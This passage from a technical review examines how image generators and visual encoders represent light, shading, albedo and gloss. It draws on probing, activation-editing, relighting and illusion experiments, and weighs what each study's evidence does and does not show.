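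Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, carried out such an intervention on an early version of Stable Diffusion. They edited depth and the position of the main object, and mention lighting and texture only as subjects for future work. Their design could still be used for shading almost unchanged.

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 images, using 15 denoising steps for each, and kept 617 after removing those that were corrupted, offensive or unsuitable. They used existing programs to label each image with a depth map and a mask of the most prominent object. They trained linear probes on 246 images and tested them on the other 371. Each of the network's 16 self-attention layers had a separate probe at each step. Each probe applied the same weights at every position and enlarged its output to the size of the image.

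They scored the object masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two masks divided by the sum of their areas and equals 1 for a perfect match. For probes of the network's decoder layers at the last step, the average Dice coefficient was 0.85 and the RMS error for depth was 0.47. The best results from a network with random weights were 0.30 and 0.95. The probes were already nearly as accurate at step 5, when the picture was still mostly noise. In one example, a standard depth estimator could not find the room's layout in the partly denoised picture until step 11.

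For the intervention, Chen and colleagues shifted the object mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically. They froze the probe and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output matched the shifted mask. Because the probe is linear, the gradient at each position is a multiple of the probe's weights, so the adjustment mostly follows the direction the probe had found. They made these adjustments in the decoder's self-attention layers during the first five steps, then let the network finish the picture with the same prompt and starting noise. For depth, they shifted the depth map and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps.

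| Edited property | Measure | After the edit | If the edit had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main object | Dice coefficient (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Depth | RMS error (lower is better) | 0.63 | 1.02 |

The figures are medians over about 1,850 edits, five for each test image. The last column compares the shifted target with the original image. Random damage to the activations would be unlikely to move an object to a chosen place, so the improvement is good evidence that these activations help determine the layout. However, the direction may not be specific to depth, because it could also carry information about which object is where.

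An equivalent experiment for light would train the probe on shading maps, alter the target so that the light came from the other side, and edit the activations to match. The shadows and highlights in the finished picture should then move, while the albedo and the objects stay as they were. (A feature from a sparse autoencoder could replace the probe's direction in such an edit.)

### Relighting a generated room

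StyLitGAN, Bhattad and Forsyth's method, changes the light by adding offsets to StyleGAN's latent code rather than to activations further inside the network. It searches for offsets that change the shading of a generated scene but not its albedo. After adding an offset, the method decomposes the new picture into albedo, shading and gloss, again with variants of Forsyth and Rock's model. The search penalises any change in albedo and any areas that are too bright or too dark, and it rewards offsets whose effects a classifier can tell apart.

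Another term keeps the search from finding the same lighting 16 times. For each offset i, Bhattad and Forsyth summarise the new shading and gloss as a coarse vector tᵢ. They form a matrix N whose entries are the products tᵢ · tⱼ and add the loss

L = −log det N

Suppose there are only two offsets, whose vectors have length 1 and dot product c. Then det N = 1 − c². If the two lightings are unrelated, c and the loss are both 0. As the lightings become identical, c approaches 1 and the loss grows without limit.

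The search used 2,000 generated images and no labels for light. Bhattad and Forsyth repeated it with 25 combinations of settings and decomposition models, pooled the offsets from the ten best and selected 16. Each offset had a similar effect in different bedrooms. Two tended to switch on the bedside lamps, and another strengthened the light from the window. Increasing one offset changed the scene smoothly from a well-lit room with the lamp off to a dim room with the lamp on.

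The most informative part of this result is that the new light appeared at the lamps, even though nothing in the losses specifies where a lamp is or that it should emit light. The decomposition model could have favoured changes that look like shading in general, but it had no information about where lamps stand. StyleGAN must therefore link lamps with the brightness around them in a form that one constant vector can change. The result is causal because moving the code changes the light in the output.

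Swapping the roles of albedo and shading in the search gave offsets that recolour surfaces while keeping the light roughly constant. Bhattad and Forsyth combined these with the relighting offsets and, judging from example images, found the two kinds largely independent.

Realism is harder to assess. After relighting, FID rose from 5.01 to 14.23 for bedrooms and from 5.02 to 37.87 for faces. Bhattad and Forsyth interpret this as evidence that the method produces lightings that StyleGAN would rarely generate by itself. Unrealistic images would also raise FID, so the increase can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight* (2024), which reused StyLitGAN's images to train a relighting model, considered numerical evaluation on them of dubious value because the scenes are generated. StyLitGAN also doesn't let users specify a particular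 lighting; they have to look at the effects of the 16 offsets and pick one.

### Locating light in Stable Diffusion

Erel, Dabral and colleagues (2025), in *PractiLight*, tested which parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 encode lighting. They took 100 pairs of images, each showing one scene under two lightings, and found starting noise from which the model could reconstruct each image. While the model reconstructed the first image, they replaced the activations in one type of layer with those from the second, then measured how closely the result resembled the second image. Replacing self-attention activations gave the closest match on all three similarity measures, especially in the decoder half of the network.

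The two images differ only in their lighting, so the result shows that self-attention layers carry that difference. It doesn't show that these layers represent lighting separately from everything else, because a layer that carried the entire picture would produce the same result.

Attention patterns in two example scenes hint at the mechanism. Early in denoising, a position inside a reflection drew information mainly from the light source. Later, it drew more from areas with similar content. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the layout of a scene settles early. *LGTM* (2026) intervenes even earlier, controlling the light by manipulating the initial noise, without any training.

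Erel and colleagues then trained a rank-8 update on the self-attention layers to output a map of the light that reaches surfaces directly from the source, including highlights. They used 4,000 rendered scenes of spheres, cubes and cuboids in a box-like room. The renderer produced the reference maps, so they were exact, unlike those in Du and colleagues' work. To relight a picture, the system predicts the light map at each denoising step, compares it with the desired map and nudges the unfinished picture to reduce the difference.

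The method worked on portraits, animals, landscapes and anime. In a study, 44 participants preferred its relighting to that of IC-Light, a system trained on about 10 million images, in 67% of comparisons. IC-Light matched the requested light more closely, with an error of 0.10 compared with 0.13, but changed the rest of the picture more. An update trained only on cubes and spheres probably could not have learned how light looks on a face, so this transfer is better evidence than the update's small size that the generator already represented lighting. But the results also depend on a separate depth estimator and a renderer, which produce the desired light map.

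The system handles only grey light. Erel and colleagues found that coloured light needed much more data, probably because the update then has to separate the light's colour from the surface's. Adding shadows and highlights was much easier than removing them completely.

Erel and colleagues also examined the eight attention heads within each layer, which compute attention patterns in parallel. They ranked the heads by how much the update had changed their weights, then swapped activations in only the highest-ranked or only the lowest-ranked head of each layer. Swapping the highest-ranked heads carried over more of the new lighting. This suggests that a few heads handle much of the lighting and could be edited directly, but Erel and colleagues leave such editing to future work.

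### Diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 1 and 2 use a U-Net, a mostly convolutional network with attention layers. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use transformers throughout. *DNF-Intrinsic* (2025) adapts the transformer from Stable Diffusion 3 to estimate albedo in indoor photographs, so generators with the newer design can be reused too.

There is less evidence about how these transformers represent light internally. Erel and colleagues examined one image from FLUX, of a lamp shining on a toy ball. The patches that drew most on the word "light" in the prompt were concentrated around the lamp. When the researchers followed the attention for two more rounds, it spread outwards in a pattern resembling that of light. But attention might spread to neighbouring patches for many other reasons, and one image isn't enough to rule them out.

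Most recent work trains transformers to control light instead of investigating what they already encode. *TokenLight* (2026) gives a diffusion transformer extra tokens for the position, colour and intensity of a light and trains it to follow them. We can infer little from its success about whether an ordinary generator has anything comparable.

Golenderov, Mazyar and colleagues (2026) used far less data in *LoRA Direction Extraction for Controllable Light Toggling in FLUX.1 Kontext*. They trained a low-rank update that switches on a lamp in a picture, using about 320 pairs of indoor images, roughly 90% of them synthetic. FLUX.1 Kontext predicts at each step how the unfinished image should change. They run it with the update at strength +s and again at −s, and take the difference between the two predictions. This cancels any effect that is the same at both strengths and leaves the part that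 reverses with the sign.

Golenderov and colleagues trained a second update to switch the lamp off, instead of using the first at negative strength, because a bright lamp can wash out the detail and colour around it, which the model then has to reconstruct. The need for a separate update may therefore come from the photograph rather than from how the model represents light. StyLitGAN can move a lamp smoothly between on and off because it starts from a code that still specifies the whole scene.

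## Relighting as a test of what visual encoders keep

Encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP have no layers that generate images, so Du and colleagues had to add an output layer to get surface normals from DINOv2. Xing and colleagues instead attach encoders to a relighting system, which takes two photographs and generates the scene in one under the light in the other. They keep the system's architecture, training data and objective fixed and change only the frozen encoder that gives it extra features. If one encoder leads to images closer to real photographs than another does, its features presumably contain more of the information needed for relighting.

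### Splitting a photograph into scene features and a lighting code

The system builds on latent intrinsics, the method of *Latent Intrinsics Emerge from Training to Relight*. The method needs photographs of the same scene under different lights, which come from the MIIW dataset. *A Dataset of Multi-Illumination Images in the Wild* (2019) describes its more than one thousand indoor scenes, each photographed under 25 lights with a chrome ball and a grey ball in the scene to record the incoming light. The training set has 985 scenes (24,625 photographs), and the remaining 30 scenes are for testing.

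An encoder turns each photograph into scene features S, which keep their positions in the image, and a lighting code L, which is one vector for the whole photograph. A decoder D then combines the scene features of one photograph with the lighting code of another:

D(S₁, L₂) ≈ scene 1 under light 2

During training, both photographs show the same scene, so the second photograph is the correct answer and nobody has to label the light. One loss penalises differences between the output and that photograph. Another penalises differences between the two photographs' scene features, which should be the same under any light. The network could reduce this second loss by giving all scenes nearly identical features, so a further term keeps the features spread out.

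There is another way to cheat. The lighting code comes from the very photograph that the decoder has to produce, so the code could carry the whole picture. To prevent this, the method lets the code make only tiny changes to the features F that enter the decoder:

F′ = F × (1 + α · tanh(m(L)))

Here m is a small network, and tanh keeps its output between −1 and 1. With α set to 0.005, the lighting code can change a feature by at most 0.5%. When the light came from photographs of other scenes, the RMS error was 0.297 with this limit and 0.471 without it. Leaving the original photograph unchanged would have given an error of 0.384, which is lower than the error from relighting without the limit.

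Setting α to 0 cuts off the lighting code, and the decoder then produces something close to an albedo map, although it was trained without any. On a benchmark of human judgements about which of two surfaces is lighter, these maps had a weighted disagreement of 29.0%. Tuning the decision threshold and smoothing the maps reduced it to 15.8%.

### Swapping the encoder

Xing and colleagues add the frozen encoder's features to the scene features:

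A = S + P(H)

H is a stack of activations from several of the encoder's layers, enlarged to the size of the image, and P is a learned projection. In the first stage, the researchers train P and the relighting system's own encoder. In the second, they hold both fixed and fine-tune a diffusion decoder, which produces the final image.

The table gives the results. LPIPS measures how much a recognition network's activations differ between two images. SSIM compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images. RADIOv2.5 is an encoder trained to imitate several others.

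| Added encoder | RMSE after stage 1 | RMSE after stage 2 | LPIPS after stage 2 (lower is better) | SSIM after stage 2 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIOv2.5 | 0.131 | 0.126 | 0.244 | 0.596 |
| MAE | 0.220 | 0.129 | 0.255 | 0.485 |
| None | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.284 | 0.553 |
| CLIP | 0.219 | 0.163 | 0.315 | 0.504 |
| DINOv3 | 0.179 | 0.165 | 0.292 | 0.530 |
| DINOv2 | 0.279 | 0.169 | 0.325 | 0.482 |

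Xing and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between recognition and photometric detail, meaning the exact brightness and colour at each point. CLIP and the DINO models learn to ignore differences in lighting and local appearance, whereas MAE has to reconstruct pixels. The encoders that recognise objects better relight worse, except RADIOv2.5, which does well at both. But CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 have nearly the same RMSE, so the trend rests mainly on their difference from MAE.

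MAE's advantage also depends on the metric and the training stage. Its SSIM is lower than that of CLIP, DINOv3 and the system with no added encoder, possibly because of blurring. In an example with shiny objects, the MAE version moved the highlight to the correct side but smeared the text on labels. After stage 1, MAE and CLIP had almost the same RMSE, and MAE gained its advantage only after the researchers fine-tuned the decoder.

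Xing and colleagues warn that RMSE, SSIM and similar measures reward matching the overall tone more than getting directional shadows and highlights right. Their user study supports this. Adding RADIOv2.5 and training for two stages lowered RMSE by 8% on matte materials and by 9% to 11% on glossy, metallic and transparent ones. But when 23 participants judged how well pictures matched the target light, the original system scored 0.44 and the two-stage version 0.21, though participants found the two-stage pictures more realistic. A third stage, which trains the system on pictures it has relit itself, raised the light-matching score to 0.75. The encoder comparison stops after stage 2, and the participants didn't compare encoders.

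### What a poor relighting score means

Adding CLIP's features made relighting worse, raising the RMSE from 0.138 with no encoder to 0.163. This is odd because the relighting system still receives the photograph, so the features remove no information, and setting the projection to zero would cancel their effect. The higher error therefore means that, in a few rounds of training, the system did not learn to use the features well or to ignore them. It doesn't mean that the features lack information about light.

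The features also enter on the scene side of the system, where the training loss rewards representations that stay the same under every light. An encoder that ignored lighting would satisfy this loss perfectly. The lighting code supplies the light, so the comparison probably depends more on whether an encoder preserves surface colour, material and fine edges than on whether it encodes illumination.

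This helps explain why DINOv2 can do best on Zhan and colleagues' shadow-matching probe but worst on relighting. To match a shadow to a chair, the probe uses features averaged over each region, and these need to link the two regions. They don't have to specify whether the shaded floor is 30% or 40% as bright as the lit floor, or how soft the shadow's edge is. A relighting system needs both details to redraw the floor.

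Some direct evidence suggests that the output of DINOv2's last layer changes little with the light. *PI-Light* (2026) compared its features for images of one scene. When only the light differed, the cosine similarity was 0.980 for one pair of images and 0.971 for another. When the light stayed the same but the image quality deteriorated, the similarity fell to 0.898. A similarity of 0.971 corresponds to an angle of about 14 degrees between the two feature vectors, which is small, but a linear probe could still recover the lighting from this change if it were consistent.

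Encoders can retain more than their training objective rewards. *Probing the Equivariance of Image Embeddings* trained probes to identify which of dozens of changes an image had undergone, such as recolouring, blurring or added noise. The probes succeeded on six types of embedding, including SimCLR, whose training rewards invariance to such changes. But the examples the paper lists do not include a change in the direction of the light.

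Features that barely change with the light are useful when a system must identify what a scene contains despite bad lighting. *PixIE* (2026) uses DINOv3 to guide the brightening of dark photographs. DINOv3's deepest layer was the least affected by low light among those tested, and DINOv3 gave better restorations than CLIP or a depth estimator. *DINOLight* (2026) similarly uses DINOv2 to help even out the lighting in a photograph.

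### Other differences between the encoders

The encoders differ in several ways besides their training objective. For instance, MAE learned from ImageNet, whereas CLIP learned from captioned images on the web. Resolution could also affect the results. The relighting system trains on images of 512 by 512 pixels, while the standard versions of MAE and CLIP learned from images of 224 by 224, so an encoder could score lower just because it handles larger images poorly.

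The fusion step adds another uncertainty because Xing and colleagues have to choose layers separately for each encoder, and the projection may handle some kinds of feature better than others. Replacing the encoder with an untrained one of the same size would show how much harm comes just from adding many unhelpful features.

RADIOv2.5 complicates the explanation based on training objectives because it was the best encoder in the comparison, yet it learned by imitating several models that included two of the worst. Siméoni lists these models as DINOv2, CLIP, another image-text model called DFN, and Segment Anything, which outlines objects. Segment Anything may have contributed the fine detail, or imitating several models at once may preserve detail that each model's own objective would discard. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train one architecture on the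 same images with different objectives, as Weng and colleagues did for DINO's masked-patch task.

Freezing the encoder makes the comparison cleaner but may understate what a network can contribute to relighting. *LumiTokens* (2026) relights scenes using an encoder originally trained to render them from new viewpoints. Freezing that encoder made relighting significantly worse than fine-tuning it along with the rest of the system.

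### Encoders trained to represent light

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* (Zhu, Pochimireddy and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of matching images together and pushes others apart. The training images were views from about 102,000 points in a virtual house, each rendered under ten lighting conditions. The ordinary version matched nearby views of the same place. The lighting-aware version reserved one eighth of the output for lighting and trained that part to match images with the same light, regardless of what they showed.

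They then trained a linear probe at each of the network's four blocks to identify the lighting condition. After ordinary training, accuracy rose through the first three blocks but fell by nearly half in the last one. With the lighting objective, the final drop was much smaller. This is better evidence for the trade-off than the comparison between CLIP and MAE, because the two versions of the network shared the same architecture and images. The results also show that the loss occurs late in the network, though only for information a linear probe can read, and only for ten lighting conditions in a virtual house.

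The lighting objective raised ImageNet accuracy slightly, from 20.2% to 21.7%, but it did not separate lighting from content very well. The lighting part of the output alone gave 10.7% accuracy on ImageNet, where guessing would give 0.1%. On ExDark, a set of photographs taken in poor light, the content part predicted the type of lighting correctly 52.1% of the time and the lighting part 48.6%. The content part was seven times as long, which may explain its lead, but it clearly kept a lot of information about lighting.

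When Zhu and colleagues also tried replacing the rendered lighting with simple changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, the benefit shrank to about the size of the variation between training runs. These changes don't move shadows or highlights, so an encoder that learns to recognise the changes has not necessarily learned about light.

Zhang, Georgiev and colleagues (2025), in *UniLight*, fine-tuned DINOv2 to represent light directly. They started from 8,020 environment maps, panoramas that record the light arriving from every direction. From each panorama they produced nine ordinary images, along with maps of the light falling on surfaces and written descriptions of the lighting. They then trained a separate encoder for each type of data to give matching items similar vectors. They also trained the encoders so that the vectors could be used to predict the panorama's spherical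 harmonics, a short list of numbers that describes roughly how much light comes from each direction.

The test was to find the match for an item among 603 candidates of another type. UniLight ranked the correct match first 24.9% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the vision-language model Qwen3-VL. CLIP scored 2.6%, but this covers only matching images with text. Training UniLight without the loss on light direction reduced its score to 10.2%.

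Some of these matches could come from content, because each image is a crop of its own panorama and shows the same room or street. Relighting is a stricter test. When Zhang and colleagues rotated the panorama and used Qwen3-VL's vectors to control an image generator, the shadows and highlights often stayed where they were, whereas they moved with UniLight's vectors. UniLight does not represent how light varies from place to place, so it can't fully describe a room with one bright corner.

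CroCo, which did best on texture gradient in DepthCues, comes closer to learning about light without a lighting objective. It fills in the missing parts of one photograph using another taken from a different viewpoint, and the lighting often differs between the two. Foggin and Smith (2026), in *CROCODILIGHT*, reasoned that CroCo must therefore estimate the light in both photographs. They froze its encoder and trained a transformer to split the patch tokens into one lighting vector and a set of tokens that stay the same under different lights. Another transformer recombines them. Training used 57,000 pairs of images, compared with about 7 million for CroCo.

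To remove a shadow, another network predicts the lighting vector for the scene without the shadow, while the scene tokens stay fixed. Foggin and Smith measured the results in PSNR, a logarithmic score on which three extra points mean half the squared error. On the ISTD+ benchmark, the predicted vector scored 30.2. Using the lighting vector from the real shadow-free photograph instead raised the score to 33.4, close to the 33.3 of OmniSR, a specialised shadow remover. The best specialised system, ShadowFormer, scored 35.4, but it also receives a mask marking the shadow. Changing one vector removes most of a shadow, so that vector must encode much of the shadow and the scene tokens little of it.

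CroCo's contribution to this ability is less clear. Foggin and Smith also trained a simpler network from scratch on the same 57,000 pairs, and it scored 29.7 on ISTD+, only half a point less. On a second shadow benchmark, SRD, the gap was 0.1 points. Pre-training made more difference to albedo, where it lowered disagreement with human judgements from 19.1% to 15.4%. So it seems that the frozen encoder helps mostly with surface colour, and that the system learns most of what it needs for shadows from the paired images. Foggin and Smith leave comparisons with other pre-trained encoders to future work.

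The lighting vector describes where light falls in the picture rather than where the lamp stands in the room, because the camera never moves in the training pairs. A single vector can also hold little detail about a shadow's outline, and the system has trouble reproducing sharp shadows.

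## Telling a change of light from a change of surface

A probe may succeed on shadows only because their pixels are darker, even if the model has not separated dim light from a dark surface. To test this, researchers need images in which pixel brightness does not match surface colour.

### The equal-pixels test

The standard example is Adelson's checker shadow, a picture of a checkerboard with a shadow across part of it. A light square inside the shadow has the same grey value as a dark square outside it, yet people see the shaded square as lighter. *MindSet* (2024), a collection of psychological tests for neural networks, gives the usual explanation that if two squares are equally bright and one is in shadow, the shaded one must have the lighter surface. The reverse case is one surface under two lights, such as a white wall half in shade, where the pixel values differ between the halves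 but people see a single white wall.

Activations that depend only on brightness would be the same for the two squares and different for the two halves of the wall. Activations that encode albedo separately from shading would show the opposite pattern. A network may well contain both kinds, so the question is whether any of its activations follow the second pattern.

To test a network, *MindSet* proposes training a decoder to output the grey value of whichever pixel a white arrow points to, then moving the arrow across the checkerboard. The network shows the illusion if the decoder outputs a higher value for the shaded square. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the training rewards the decoder for outputting the pixel's grey value regardless of the lighting.

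A positive result would also be ambiguous. The shaded square is surrounded by darker squares and the unshaded one by lighter squares, so a network could reproduce the human response by comparing each square with its neighbours, without estimating the light.

### Illusion-sensitive channels in denoising models

Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, searched for illusion-like responses inside six diffusion models and four classifiers. They used 35 images, each containing two regions of identical colour that people see as different because of their surroundings, and a control version of each image with the misleading surroundings removed. These are colour-contrast illusions, with no cast shadows to discount.

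Ranka and Chopra added a little noise to each image, ran it through the frozen model once and recorded the activations at every layer. For the main measure on the U-Nets, they took the value of the strongest channel at each position, averaged these values within each region and subtracted one region's average from the other's. The effect size d is the mean of this difference across the images divided by its standard deviation. They count 0.5 as a medium effect.

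| Model | Training | Highest effect size (absolute d) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion U-Net | denoising faces | 0.98 |
| Pixel diffusion U-Net | denoising faces | 0.72 |
| DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer | denoising ImageNet | 0.71 |
| Pixel diffusion U-Net | denoising churches | 0.66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | denoising captioned images | 0.66 |
| Pixel diffusion U-Net | denoising bedrooms | 0.57 |
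| ResNet-50 | category labels | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | category labels | 0.29 |
| VGG-19 | category labels | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/16 | category labels | 0.21 |

Ranka and Chopra conclude that the denoising objective matters more than the architecture. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears in the table. On clean images, the church model's highest effect was 0.47 and ResNet-50's was 0.44. One of five untrained copies of DiT-XL/2 reached 0.74, more than the trained model. Searching many layers also produces large values by chance. When the researchers randomly swapped the two regions' labels in the church model, the highest value across all layers and noise levels exceeded 0.69 in 5% of trials. The church model's 0.66 is below that threshold, but it is more credible than a value found by searching, because they had chosen its layer in advance and its permutation test gave p = 0.028.

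For the intervention, the researchers calculated d for each channel of the church model and selected those with an absolute value of at least 0.5. At one layer in the middle of the network, 140 of 512 channels qualified. Setting these to zero reduced the difference between the regions at the next attention layer by 43.8%, while doing the same to 140 random channels reduced it by 4.7% on average. The first figure is inflated because the researchers selected and tested the channels on the same images. When they selected channels on 34 images and tested them on the remaining one, the median reduction was 21.8%.

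Disabling the selected channels barely changed the output picture. The change in the brightness difference between the two regions was within the range for random channels. At the middle layer, disabling the selected channels changed the picture overall 18% to 21% more than disabling random ones at low noise. One layer later, it changed the picture 9% to 14% less.

In another test, Ranka and Chopra copied activations from an illusion image into the reconstruction of its control image. This didn't measurably shift the pixels in any of four models, and they call the illusion signals "perceptual phantoms" because they exist inside the network but don't reach the output. However, the test apparently can't detect even an obvious change, because the pixels also didn't shift in the positive control, which added a large brightness offset to the activations in a single denoising step.

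There is also a simpler reason to expect no effect. A denoiser's task is to reproduce pixels, and the two regions have identical pixels, so a good denoiser should output identical regions whatever it encodes about their surfaces. The results in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) fit this explanation. Simple image-restoration networks shifted the brightness of their outputs in the direction humans perceive in about 80% of cases, while a much deeper denoiser barely altered the images.

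Two other results suggest that the internal signal comes from local contrast. Ranka and Chopra rotated each picture by 180 degrees, then pasted the two regions and their immediate backgrounds back in place. The signal in the middle layers did not fall reliably, so it seems to depend on what is next to the regions rather than on the wider scene. On a greyscale contrast illusion, activations at one layer had a correlation of 0.78 with FLODOG, a model of human brightness perception. FLODOG uses filters to compare each area with its surroundings and doesn't estimate the light.

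### Colour constancy

Colour constancy is the ability to judge a surface's colour correctly under lights of different colours. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, trained a small convolutional network to do this. Each image showed an object floating in a rendered room, and the network had to pick the object's surface colour from 1,600 standard colour samples. They trained one version, DeepCC, on scenes under many natural lights and another, Deep65, on scenes under only one kind of daylight.

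DeepCC, which was trained under varied light, had a median accuracy of 80% under four new lights. Deep65, which was trained without that variation, had a median accuracy of 0%, even though it had been better at its own task (86% compared with 76%). Varying the light during training was therefore necessary for accuracy under the new lights.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on each of DeepCC's five layers to identify the surface colour. They scored the probes with a constancy index, which is 1 when the probe picks the correct sample and near 0 when its error is as large as the colour shift caused by the light. The index rose almost steadily from the first layer to the last. Removing six coloured patches from the back wall made no significant difference in the first two layers but slowed the rise from the third onwards. The later layers evidently use information from elsewhere in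 the room.

Placing the object in a room lit by a different light reduced median accuracy to 0%. The error increased with the difference between the two lights (correlation 0.59). This would be expected if the network inferred the light from the room, but a network that compared the object's colour with the wall's would fail in the same way. The probes predict the surface colour and not the light, so they can't show which method the network uses.

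DeepCC probably does more than estimate one light colour for the whole picture. Flachot and colleagues tested the standard correction, dividing every pixel by the light's true colour. The median colour error was still 2.9 units, compared with 0 for DeepCC. A single global correction misses, for example, light that bounces off nearby walls.

*Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) compares people and a network on the same test. The researchers showed people a grey lizard in virtual reality, changed the light and asked them to find it among five lizards. One had the same albedo as the original, and another reflected the same light to the eye as the original had before the change. Choosing the first scores 100 and choosing the second scores 0. The network predicts surface colour at every pixel, and the researchers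 derived its choice from those predictions. They then disabled one cue at a time. The table gives the change in score from the ordinary scene.

| Disabled cue | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average scene colour, by recolouring surfaces | −74.5 | −87.1 | −67.2 | −78.4 |
| Average scene colour, by adding objects | −21.0 | −37.1 | −10.7 | −64.0 |
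| Brightest region | −8.0 | −0.1 | −1.4 | −11.3 |
| Colour immediately around the lizard | −23.8 | −17.0 | −14.4 | −16.1 |

The researchers argue that the resemblance supports the idea that constancy relies on several scene cues, with no explicit estimate of the light. But they had fine-tuned the network's decoder on the ordinary versions of these two scenes under all five lights. The network could have learned the usual colour of the walls or grass, and recolouring them would then cause errors. In a second experiment, fixing the colour around the lizard hurt people's performance only when that colour contrasted with the light, but it lowered the network's score about equally either way.

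### Gloss without labels

Both colour networks learned from the correct surface colours, but Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained theirs without labels in *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*. They used ten copies of a PixelVAE, a generative network that compresses each image into a code of ten numbers and predicts the image pixel by pixel with the help of that code. The 10,000 training images showed bumpy surfaces, either glossy or nearly matte, under six natural lighting environments.

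A linear classifier on the unlabelled network's ten-number code distinguished glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3% accuracy. Accuracy was practically the same, at 99.4%, using a layer of the same size from a network trained with gloss labels. Classification of the six lighting environments was about 30 percentage points more accurate from the unlabelled network's code than from the labelled network's. Training with gloss labels evidently did less to preserve information about the light.

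However, the codes did not fully separate light from surface. In a two-dimensional map of the codes, glossy images formed a separate cluster for each lighting environment, while matte images formed one large cluster. That makes sense, since a glossy surface mirrors its surroundings and a matte one blurs them.

The unlabelled network's errors are more informative than its accuracy because they resemble people's errors. People tend to judge bumpier surfaces as glossier even when the material is the same. For 18 of 20 sequences in which only the bumpiness changed, the network trained without labels correctly predicted whether perceived gloss would rise steadily or peak in the middle. The predictions of the network trained with labels mostly ran opposite to human judgements. For 50 new surfaces with varying gloss, the unlabelled network's predictions explained 84% of the variation in people's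 ratings, while the true gloss settings in the renderer explained 73%.

Storrs and colleagues also tested whether the code affects the output. They shifted the code both ways along the direction the classifier found, generated new pictures, and had 20 people rank them by gloss. The rankings closely followed the shifts, so the network uses this direction when it generates images.

The network seems to base its gloss predictions partly on the size, contrast and sharpness of highlights. These three measures became easier to decode in successive layers, and a combination of them in the layer before the code had a correlation of 0.80 with the predicted gloss. Weakening any of them in the image lowered the predicted gloss. The measures are a good guide to gloss, but they also change with the lighting and the surface's shape, which would explain why the network makes human-like mistakes.

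### Albedo from pre-trained encoders

In *Comparing Deep Neural Network Architectures as Models of Human Lightness*, a 2025 Vision Sciences Society poster, Patel, Murray and colleagues tested whether features learned for other tasks are enough to estimate albedo. They trained decoders to produce albedo maps from the features of three convolutional encoders and a transformer, which had been pre-trained on either object recognition or depth estimation. Frozen encoders did only slightly worse than fine-tuned ones, so the pre-trained features contain enough information to estimate albedo, though the decoders may do much of the separating of surface from lighting.

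All the models responded to six families of lightness illusion in the same direction as people. Shadowed areas often had the most influence on these responses, which suggests some sensitivity to light. The responses were weaker for most control images, but not for those of the argyle illusion, a pattern of diamonds in which some bands look shaded. *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions* reports that people saw little or no illusion in a control version of that figure. If the poster used a similar control, its models were responding to something other than the apparent shading. The poster's abstract gives no effect sizes, so the strength of this evidence is hard to judge.

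### A light estimate or local contrast?

Local contrast is often a reliable guide to albedo, because when a surface and its neighbours move into shade together, the ratios between their luminances stay the same. Networks can learn this relationship from examples. In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, small networks learned to predict the albedo of a central patch. Their average error rose from 0.171 to 0.20 when a uniform background replaced the usual variety of surfaces, and people's lightness constancy also declines in plain scenes. But extra surfaces provide more evidence about the light as well as more contrasts, so the result is consistent with either estimating the light or relying on local contrast.

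Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, separated them by manipulating the two cues independently. Their rendered scenes contained a reference patch in the shadow of a large sphere and a second patch in the light of a lamp. People adjusted the second patch until its surface seemed to match the first. The researchers scored each match with the Thouless ratio:

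τ = (log r − log r₀) / (log r₁ − log r₀)

Here r is the albedo the person chose, r₁ is the correct albedo and r₀ is the albedo that would make the pixels equal. Suppose the reference has an albedo of 0.4 and the second patch receives four times as much light. An albedo of 0.1 would make the pixels equal and scores 0, the correct albedo of 0.4 scores 1, and an albedo of 0.2 scores 0.5.

The researchers ran the same test on a network they had trained to produce maps of albedo and incoming light. In ordinary scenes, the average score was 0.32 for people and 0.79 for the network. In one altered version, the area around each patch had the same brightness, so local contrast favoured matching the pixels. People's score dropped to 0.09, while the network's did not change significantly. In another version, the researchers removed the cast shadows from the floor but left both patches and their immediate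 surroundings unchanged. People did about as well as before, but the network did much worse. Its light map now showed roughly equal light on both patches, and the network gave the brighter patch a much higher albedo.

People therefore relied mainly on local contrast in these scenes, while the network used an estimate of the light. But this network had learned from exact maps of both quantities in scenes with sharp shadows, so models trained to recognise or generate images may use a different strategy. The rotation test by Ranka and Chopra suggests that such models rely on local contrast, but it covered only colour illusions in one model.

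Noise in rendered images can also reveal the correct answer. Ray tracing, which simulates individual paths of light, tends to leave more noise in shadowed areas. When Flachot and colleagues trained the network on ray-traced images, its score rose to 0.97 and hardly changed when they removed the floor shadows. It still scored slightly above zero when noise was the only remaining clue. A test of constancy therefore needs a condition in which success should be impossible.

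The same design would work on a frozen general-purpose model such as DINOv2 or Stable Diffusion. Researchers could train a linear probe to predict albedo in ordinary scenes, then vary local contrast and distant shadows separately. If the probe's predictions changed when they removed only a distant shadow, local contrast could not explain the change.

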